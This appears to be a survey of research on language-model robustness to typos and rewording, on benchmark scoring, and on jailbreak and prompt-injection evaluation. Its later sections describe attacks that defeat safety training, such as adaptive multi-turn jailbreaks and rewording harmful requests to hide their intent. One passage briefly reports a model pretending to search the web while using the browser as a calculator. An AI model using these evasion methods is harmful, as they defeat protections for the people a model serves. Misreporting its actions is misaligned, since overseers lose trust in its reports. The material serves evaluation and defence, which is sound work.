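The study's "agents" are repeated answers from the same model, combined by vote. With ten answers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 78.9% on clean problems and from 60.6% to 70.2% on misspelled ones, so the gap stayed at 8 or 9 points. The average loss from the heaviest punctuation also grew slightly, from 3.6 to 4.2 points, although Alavi and colleagues write that voting largely neutralises the effect of punctuation. Voting can correct occasional slips but not a misreading that the model repeats every time.

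The results for individual models bear more directly on prediction. Mistral-7B lost the most points to heavy punctuation and the fewest to misspellings. This is weak evidence that the two losses are unrelated, because the model solved only 39.5% of the clean problems and so had fewer points to lose. The three models with similar clean scores make a better comparison, and the table shows their results for single answers.

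| Model | Clean score (%) | Points lost to heavy punctuation | Points lost to R²ATA typos | Points lost to human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

All three tests ranked these models in the same order, though the constructed tests underestimated the losses. A ranking of three models is very weak evidence, and it also matches the small differences in their clean scores. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if constructed typos were a fair guide to human ones. Similarly, the several points that recent models lost to generated typos in *Brittlebench* may better indicate which models handle typos well than how much users' own typos reduce performance.

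### Messages to deployed models

None of these seven studies tested models on messages people had sent to a chatbot. The closest natural inputs are the Reddit posts in the translation study and the Google searches in Natural Questions. Neither resembles a long conversation in which someone pastes an email, changes their mind and leaves out a detail. The studies also don't include distractor clauses like the one about the kiwis, so they give no direct evidence on whether ignoring such clauses makes a model more reliable with real customers.

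Such a comparison is difficult partly because real messages have no answer key. People have to judge the replies, and they may disagree about what a good reply to an ambiguous request is. A study would also need many models. If six models showed a correlation of 0.5 between constructed and natural results, a standard 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. With 50 models, it would run from about 0.26 to 0.68. This second interval would be somewhat wider if many of the models came from the same few families and shared their errors.

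## How current models respond to rewording, typos and irrelevant text

Until someone makes that comparison, the best evidence on recent models comes from benchmark questions that researchers have misspelled, reworded or surrounded with irrelevant text. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict one another, partly because they measured different things. Two report that such changes still affect strong models. A third attributes much of the apparent sensitivity to faulty scoring, and the fourth finds that models become consistent on a task once they have mastered it.

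### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* alters questions from eight existing benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, in ways that should not change the correct answer. A program misspells words, deletes common ones, splits or merges words, or inserts extra spaces. It can also add five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The altered questions also include paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table gives average scores on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the points each model lost.

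| Model | Unaltered score (%) | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Worst of three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | Gained 1.8 |

The typo setting is severe, since the program misspells about half the words. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest changes and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Human experts mostly agreed with its judgments on a smaller sample, so the answer keys are probably still correct. But people might also do worse on text this garbled, and the study has no human scores for comparison. The study also tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made its results worse than those a typical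 user would see.

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, about 21 points, when the prompt was in quotation marks. When the quoted prompt also included solved examples, the model scored 10.7%. Guessing would score about 25%, since most questions have four options, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. The instructions told models to put their choice inside a special tag, and a program read only what was in the tag. A missing tag would still be a problem for a developer whose software depends on it, but it doesn't mean the model didn't know the answer.

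On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code no longer ran. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% under word-level changes, although the logic of its code was often correct.

Among the six models with downloadable weights, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap, even a single one between neighbours, which leaves the rank correlation at 0.94 (1 means identical rankings). The correlation averaged 0.91 for spaces added around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for line breaks and quotation marks.

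Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45 points, far more than any single change did. The order in which the program applied the changes also affected accuracy.

### Difficult questions and sensitive ones

Two models can each average 50% over many wordings of the same questions but differ in how rewording affects them. One might get the same half of the questions right however they are worded, so its results vary only between questions. The other might get every question right in half of its wordings, so all of its variation comes from wording.

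*Brittlebench* measures this difference by splitting up the variance of a model's results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question, $P$ the version of the prompt and $R$ the run, meaning one attempt at answering. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big].$$

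The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty for the model. The second measures sensitivity to the prompt, and the third measures how much the result changes when the model answers the same prompt again. In the example, the total variance is 0.25 for both models. The first term accounts for all of it in the first model and none of it in the second.

The study ran each version only once, so it could not separate the last two terms. It reports their sum as a share of total variance, called the brittleness score. The score is therefore an upper bound on sensitivity to the prompt. It was roughly 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

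How far the bound lies above the true value depends on the model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered the same survey prompt ten times. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between runs was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on one survey measure and 0.77 on the other. Testing a model like GPT-5.4-mini with one run per prompt would make it look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how to estimate this run-to-run noise separately by sampling several answers to each question.

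The brittleness score is also a share of the variance, not of the answers, so it can be high even when a model makes few mistakes. A model that is right 98% of the time would have a brittleness score close to 100% if its errors were scattered evenly over questions and wordings.

On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more than half of the variance came from differences between versions of the same question. The researchers suggest that models have become similarly competent on these tests, so wording now accounts for more of the variance. Guessing could have the same effect on GPQA, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option each time the text changes.

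### Gains and losses that cancel out

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of meaningless random letter strings before each benchmark question. They ran each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using each of ten random texts twice.

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with text $j$. With $M$ texts and $N$ items, the change on one item and the instability of the model are

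$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0},\qquad \mathcal{I}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

Instability counts gains and losses alike. Worst-tail degradation counts only harm. If $\Delta_{(1)}\le\Delta_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the changes in order from the worst, and $m$ is the number of items in the worst $K$ percent, it is

$$\mathcal{W}_K=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

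An invented test of four items shows how these measures can differ from the average.

| Item | Right without added text | Right with added text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| B | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| C | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The average doesn't change, but instability is (40 + 30 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 20 points. If the worst tail means the worst quarter of the items, which is one item here, worst-tail degradation is 40 points. Someone who relies on the model for questions like A would notice the difference.

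Zhang and colleagues used the worst tenth. GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 points across four benchmarks. The next table shows the GPQA results for models using no reasoning or as little as their settings allow.

| Model | Score without added text (%) | Average change | Instability | Average loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
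| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

A 12.2-point loss on a tenth of the items lowers the overall score by only about 1.2 points, which gains on other items can easily offset. Mistral Large 3's average fell by only 3.0 points, although the worst tenth of items alone would have lowered it by 5.3.

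Chance would produce some of this even if the added text did nothing. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 runs will typically differ by around 16 points. Picking the worst tenth afterwards selects the questions whose scores chance lowered most. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues drew "before" and "after" groups 1,000 times from only the runs without added text, calculated the same measures, and subtracted the average from the observed result. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, the observed loss was 28.9 points and the chance level was 16.8, so chance accounted for more than half of the observed loss.

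They also used one half of the runs to select the worst tenth and the other half to measure its loss. The loss was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 6.9 to 24.4) and 61.7 points for Mistral Large 3. The effect is real for both models, but its size for GPT-5.5 is quite uncertain.

Different models had trouble with different questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average correlation between two models' item-by-item changes was 0.00. Within one model the changes were fairly repeatable, so noise doesn't explain the lack of agreement. A test set made of the questions that random letters caused GPT-5.5 to miss would therefore be of little use for evaluating Mistral Large 3.

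One question asks for 22 / 2 + 9 and offers ten options. With the random letters in front of the question, GPT-5.4 wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Without them, it also chose 19 at first, but then worked out the sum and corrected its answer to 20. The prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation, and a model without reasoning tends to choose an answer before doing the arithmetic.

Reasoning helped a lot with such slips. Low reasoning effort sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Going from medium to high effort didn't reduce worst-tail degradation further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. With high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors mostly disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, typos, deleted words and extra spaces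 lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it.

Earlier questions and answers caused the most instability in GPT-5.4, and such a history resembles a long conversation in which a user changes the subject. Random web pages and random letters also caused instability. Few people paste thousands of random letters into a chat, but as few as ten tokens of them had some effect.

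Paraphrasing can also produce gains and losses in accuracy that cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Paraphrasing turned 11.3% of its right answers wrong and 7.2% of its wrong answers right. Because the model had more wrong answers to begin with, each change affected about 4% of all questions. It answered every paraphrase correctly for only 25.0% of the questions.

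Text that looks relevant lowers accuracy more than filler does, on average. *QMFOL* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic problems, and accuracy fell, though less for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning than for most other models. For Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, 600 tokens of filler barely changed the score (76.7% to 75.7%). These scores are averages, so they can't show whether the filler changed individual answers.

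### How scoring can create sensitivity

Earlier work had reported that wording greatly affects scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this reported sensitivity came from the scoring method. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and scored the results in two ways.

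The older way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model gives to the options as the next piece of text, without having it write an answer. If a template asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option", the probabilities of the bare options at that point may be a poor guide to what the model would choose. For questions about stories, the older method is the F1 score, which gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the answer key has "50 years".

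In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question, the right answer and the model's written reply, and judged whether the reply matched the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and 0.5 points with Gemini as the judge.

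Rankings became more stable as well. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Older scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues also report higher figures for the judge on the three multiple-choice tests, from 0.90 to 0.95, but those include three commercial models that the older method could not score. On the same four models, rankings on GPQA still changed considerably. MATH was stable under both methods because its scoring program recognises different ways of writing the same expression. This suggests that a language model isn't always necessary for scoring if a program can match equivalent answers.

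Scoring the much older Llama-2-7B-chat with a judge cut its standard deviation from 14 points to less than two, so newer models alone don't explain the improvement. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that even in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, scoring by probability still depends on how the options are phrased. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding items, prompt versions and repeated runs reduces random variation but not the effect of the scoring method.

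People then checked 3,600 replies to 300 questions, each asked with 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness. But for the other 27% (48% on GPQA), at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. The study's average scores are stable under fair scoring, but its human check shows that individual answers are much less stable.

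Models used as judges can be sensitive to wording too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer judging prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 100% to 98%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether six features of the judging prompt, including length and role, explain how well judges agree. The six features explained agreement no better than a random grouping of the prompts, so there is no obvious rule for writing a good one.

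Formatting errors probably explain part of the drops in *Brittlebench*, since its program also reads answers from a fixed place, but some sensitivity clearly remains without them. In the test of step-by-step reasoning, the researchers left out questions where they couldn't extract an answer. Claude Opus 4.5, answering without step-by-step reasoning, still lost 2.8 points to typos, deleted words and extra spaces, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same changes in the main results. The gap isn't a clean measure of formatting errors, because the two figures weight the benchmarks differently. Rigid matching can't explain the results in *The Illusion of Robustness*, because there GPT-5.4-mini graded the final answer in each reply.

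### Whether robustness follows mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets. They ran each item in 24 variations, combining two wordings, two numbers of solved examples, three levels of random noise (such as tabs in place of spaces) and two temperature settings. A model counted as consistent on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

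Consistency rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the pairs of models and datasets. On the IMDB film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and consistent on 81% to 94% of the items. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, that researchers may need to measure it less, and that models are ready for deployment on the older tasks they have mastered.

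Part of the relation is a ceiling effect. A model that is always right must always give the same answer. More exactly, if a model's average accuracy over the 24 variations is $a$, the share of items it gets right every time is at least

$$1-24(1-a).$$

An accuracy of 99.9% guarantees at least 97.6% consistency. An accuracy of 97% guarantees only 28%, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain the much higher consistency on IMDB.

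Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline of $a^{24}$, the consistency expected if a model with accuracy $a$ had the same chance of answering every item correctly in every variation. The models far exceeded this baseline, but any mixture of easy and hard items would push consistency above it, whether or not mastery makes a model robust. For example, a model that is always right on 90 of 100 items and right half the time on the other ten has an accuracy of 95%. Its baseline is 29%, but its actual consistency is about 90%.

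The 92.4% also comes largely from differences between datasets. Average accuracy ran from 97% on IMDB film reviews to 45% on GPQA's graduate science questions, and models can be expected to answer less consistently on harder questions. Comparing models on one dataset is a better test of whether accuracy can stand in for robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model gave the same answer every time on 78% of items and the smaller on only 56%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would have missed this difference.

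The scoring method may also strengthen the correlation. The study required an exact match with the expected answer, so a model that sometimes added extra words would score lower on both accuracy and consistency, even if it always chose the same answer.

Results on other models also count against the general claim. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.2% and 80.2% on MMLU-Pro, yet random letters lowered their scores on their worst tenth by 26.2 and 10.0 points. Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's MMLU accuracy slightly, from the base model's 72.5% to 73.8%, but it also raised instability from 3.7 to 6.3 points. *The Illusion of Robustness* reports that most of the rise in Olmo-3-7B's instability during later training came from the stages that teach a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences.

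In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), deepseek-r1:14b's accuracy on a logic task did not clearly drop with 32 irrelevant rules but fell to 65% with 64. Several other models, including the smaller qwen3.5-9b, still had perfect accuracy with 128. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), reasoning before answering made GPT-4.1 mini less sensitive to the order of the options but made Claude Haiku 4.5 more sensitive. Accuracy did not clearly change for either model.

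A model with a low score can still be stable, sometimes for a trivial reason. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include results from an earlier benchmark in which Llama 3.1 8B solved 4% of a set of financial questions and had the highest robustness score of 14 models. That score measured how much results varied, and the results of a model that is nearly always wrong can't vary much. GPT-5.5 is a better example. It answered half of the SimpleQA questions correctly and had an instability of only 2.4 points, perhaps because it either has learned such a fact or hasn't.

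Models still seem to answer more consistently on tasks they are good at. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, answers changed more on questions where the model had been unsure to begin with, although the correlation was a modest 0.21. The evidence supports using a model's accuracy on a task as a first guess about its consistency there, but not as a substitute for measuring it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that consistency and robustness need their own tests because greater capability doesn't automatically improve them.

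Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to light changes that preserve meaning. They tested no commercial models because of the cost, and they say the result may not extend to strong attacks, changes in meaning or models that use tools.

### What the studies disagree about

A hypothetical model that answers 100 questions, each worded two ways, can fit all four accounts at once. It gets 70 right in both wordings, 10 only in the first and 10 only in the second, and it gives the same wrong answer to the last 10 both times.

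| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy, as in *Flaw or Artifact?* | 0 points (80% both times) |
| Share of variance within questions, as in *Brittlebench* | 31% |
| Instability, with the first wording as the baseline | 20 points |
| Loss on the worst tenth | 100 points |
| Share of questions with the same answer both times | 80% |

These results suggest that wording matters little when comparing average scores, but it can matter a great deal to someone who asks an important question once, because the results for 20 of the questions depend on the wording.

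The results on rankings also conflict less than they appear to. For paraphrases alone, the rank correlations in *Brittlebench* are 0.84 to 0.89, within the range that Hua and colleagues found with a judge. Most of the severe reordering in *Brittlebench* came from quotation marks and line breaks, which Hua and colleagues' templates did not test in the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether models become robust as they master a task, and comparisons between equally accurate models favour those who doubt it. It is also unclear why GPT-5 lost up to 5.7 points on paraphrases when Claude Opus 4.5 and the Qwen models lost little or nothing on the same questions. GPT-5 may be unusually sensitive to rewording when it does little reasoning, or it may have left out the answer tag more often. Repeated runs, a judge that reads the whole reply and a higher reasoning setting would distinguish these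 explanations, though GPT-5 already has several successors.

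## Deliberate attackers and tests of harmful requests

A fraudster who wants a model's help looks for an input on which its safety training fails, whereas someone who mistypes a question still wants a correct answer. A weakness that affects one ordinary request in a million adds almost nothing to total error in use, but that rarity doesn't protect against an attacker who knows about the weakness and can send the same type of request every time.

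Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.6%, this is about 9% for 15 attempts and 45% for 100. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. One uses a fixed list of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra, which OpenAI expected because the prompts targeted models like them. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, so a high score reflects more than familiarity with one attacker's style. But, as with ChatGPT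 on AdvGLUE, the prompts were not designed to find the newer model's own weaknesses.

In the other test, the attacker talks to Astra over several turns and changes its strategy in response to the replies. The attacker gets $n$ attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Both tests leave out the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

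A model can get a perfect score on a fixed list of attacks and still be vulnerable to others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of known prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. On attacks that arrive through connected services, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The two tests use different attacks and settings, but Sol's perfect score on the first didn't mean it could resist prompt injection in general.

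*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct comparison from 2025. Researchers designed attacks to counter 12 published defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports on those defences had given failure rates near zero. Developers can also update their tests as attackers change, as Anthropic did with its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5.

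### Training on imitated human attacks

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether artificial attacks help prepare a model for attacks that nobody has tried yet. They started with a BERT-Large model trained on SNLI, MNLI and the first round of Adversarial NLI, and trained it further on examples generated by several programs. They used the second and third rounds, which people had written against stronger models, to represent future attacks.

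Three of the programs altered or generated text without learning how people attack. One was TextFooler, which swaps words. The other two used T5, a text generator that was no better at the task than BERT. In direct imitation, T5 learned from the first-round items to write a new statement for a given passage and label. Steered imitation added a small classifier that guided the choice of each word towards text that fit the label. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

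| Extra training examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Steered imitation | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Word swaps lowered BERT's scores on the first two rounds and raised its third-round score by less than two points, leaving it below the 33% expected from guessing. Imitation raised the scores on both later rounds by about 7 to 11 points. When steered imitation learned from ordinary SNLI and MNLI items instead, BERT scored only about 34% on the later rounds, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the human attacks.

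The other task was hate speech detection, and people had again written texts to fool a model over several rounds. Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random hateful text as more hateful than a random harmless one. Direct imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round it imitated. Steered imitation raised AUC on the two later rounds from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but these gains are no larger than the uncertainty from three training runs. TextFooler lowered both scores by about 0.01. The evidence that imitation helps against future attacks therefore comes mainly from Adversarial NLI.

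About a thousand human examples were enough for direct imitation to produce useful training data. When the imitation used 1,024 examples, BERT scored 36.5% and 36.1% on the later rounds. With 500, the gain on the second round disappeared. But BERT itself had already trained on all 16,900 first-round examples, so this doesn't show that a thousand human examples are enough to defend a model.

TextFooler's examples fooled BERT more often than the imitations did (98% against 87% and 88%, counting only correctly labelled examples), but they were less useful for training. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that training on an attack's examples will prepare a model for human attacks.

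These models are old, and the improved BERT was less accurate on SNLI and MNLI. Sinha and colleagues also didn't ask people to attack the improved model. The later rounds were fixed lists, whereas a new attacker would look for whatever errors remained.

### The wording of AdvBench and HarmBench

Many tests of harmful requests don't involve an attack. AdvBench, published in 2023, is a set of 520 short requests for harmful help. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), its makers selected the requests by hand and judged their harmfulness themselves, and safety-trained models already refused nearly all of them at the time. Researchers still use the set. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sends the requests unchanged and describes the result as compliance with "an unadorned harmful request", which is a fair description of the score.

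In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in the combined text of AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set. They found that openly incriminating language, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught", was unusually common. The count does not measure what share of the requests contain such phrases.

They argue that even unskilled wrongdoers seldom write this way, because they have a reason to hide what they want. This is plausible, but the word counts come from the benchmarks, not from records of real misuse. Some people probably do ask bluntly, and a model should refuse them, but a test set made up mostly of blunt requests leaves out more careful attackers.

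The requests also repeat one another. Over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another by an automatic measure of similarity, at a strict threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. Short requests with the same opening words can score as similar even when they ask for different things, so the looser threshold probably exaggerates the repetition. Golchin and Wetter kept 207 of the 520 requests for their own tests. A model that has learned to refuse one common request may get credit for it many times.

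The overt wording seems to make models look much safer than they are. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, refused most of the original requests but complied with most of the versions that kept the harmful aim and dropped the overt language. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two versions differed by more than a few words and a language model judged the replies. The gap was large for every model, though, so a near-perfect refusal rate on AdvBench is weak evidence that a model will refuse someone who hides their purpose.

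Newer sets can acquire the same bias through selection. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and drew 500 of its 1,840 test prompts from the harmful group. In the paper's words, this "selects unambiguously harmful prompts". The selection makes the right response clear, but it excludes requests that could be either innocent or malicious, and a careful attacker would want a request to look like one of these.

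### Risk as a function of effort

Even when a test uses real attacks, the success rate may not show how hard the attacker had to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe one model that complies immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers propose measuring the computation an attacker needs, known in computer security as the work factor.

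Suppose researchers run $N$ attack trials, and trial $i$ first succeeds on attempt $t_i$. Let $\bar C(\lambda)$ be the average computation per trial when the attacker may make up to $\lambda$ attempts and stops after a success. The risk at that budget, and the computation needed to reach a chosen risk $\tau$, are

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[t_i\le\lambda],\qquad C_\tau=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge\tau\}.$$

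Plotting $R$ against $\bar C$ gives a curve of risk against effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues set $\tau$ at 50% and call $C_\tau$ infinite if the attack doesn't reach 50% within ten attempts.

The curve depends on the attack. Additional safety training for the small model Qwen3-4B lowered one attack's success rate within ten attempts from 98% to 75%, but raised another's from 36% to 67%. An attacker can choose the easiest method that works, and may know one that the researchers didn't try, so the measured effort is best read as the most that a well-informed attacker would need.

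Computation is also an imperfect measure of effort. The most computationally intensive of the three attacks needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But the total includes running the target model, and the larger one has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the difference would remain even if the attack needed the same number of attempts on both. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot doesn't run the model themselves, and may care more about fees, time and the risk of losing their account.

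### What safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 (81%) test only known risks, typically with prepared prompts, and 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. A pass rate gives an insult the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Only 72 state which risks they don't cover. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety also depends on who is asking and why, and that tests of isolated prompts ignore both.

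Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and request counts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024.

| Category | Refusal rate (%) | Requests per 100,000 | Not refused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
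| Self-harm | 97.8 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1 | 140 | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6 | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8 | 5,930 | 901 |

The last column follows the paper's formula, but the paper's printed values for violence and sexual content, about 1,150 and 120, do not. The estimated number of failures differs by a factor of about 800, even though the refusal rates look fairly similar. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests in the same category, which nobody has shown.

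Weighting failures by frequency makes sense when each one does limited harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz says he doesn't much mind if an attacker can get hateful statements out of a model, as long as they are rare in practice. The same reasoning would be dangerous if applied to help with a biological weapon, because one success could be catastrophic.

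### Tests drawn from real conversations

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are an adversarial test set of real conversations, selected because the company's existing models did not yet handle them well. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI called the conversations "representative of production data". By the GPT-5.4 card, it had changed this to "challenging examples from production data" and warned that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra repeat the warning. Astra's card also includes a similar warning for a test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

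The GPT-5.6 card also estimates how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI took a random sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic graders to check for violations. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break the harassment policy, and that the rate for sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes conversations with images or audio.

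Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked this method against what happened after several releases. Their study compares adversarial scores with real use more directly than the spelling and question-answering experiments do, though it concerns misbehaviour rather than wrong answers. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Tossing a coin would get at least 7 right half the time. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but it gives no sign that scores on the difficult prompts predict changes in ordinary use.

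The replay method also makes large errors. For GPT-5.4, its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change. It predicted that the model would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations instead, but the predictions are typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

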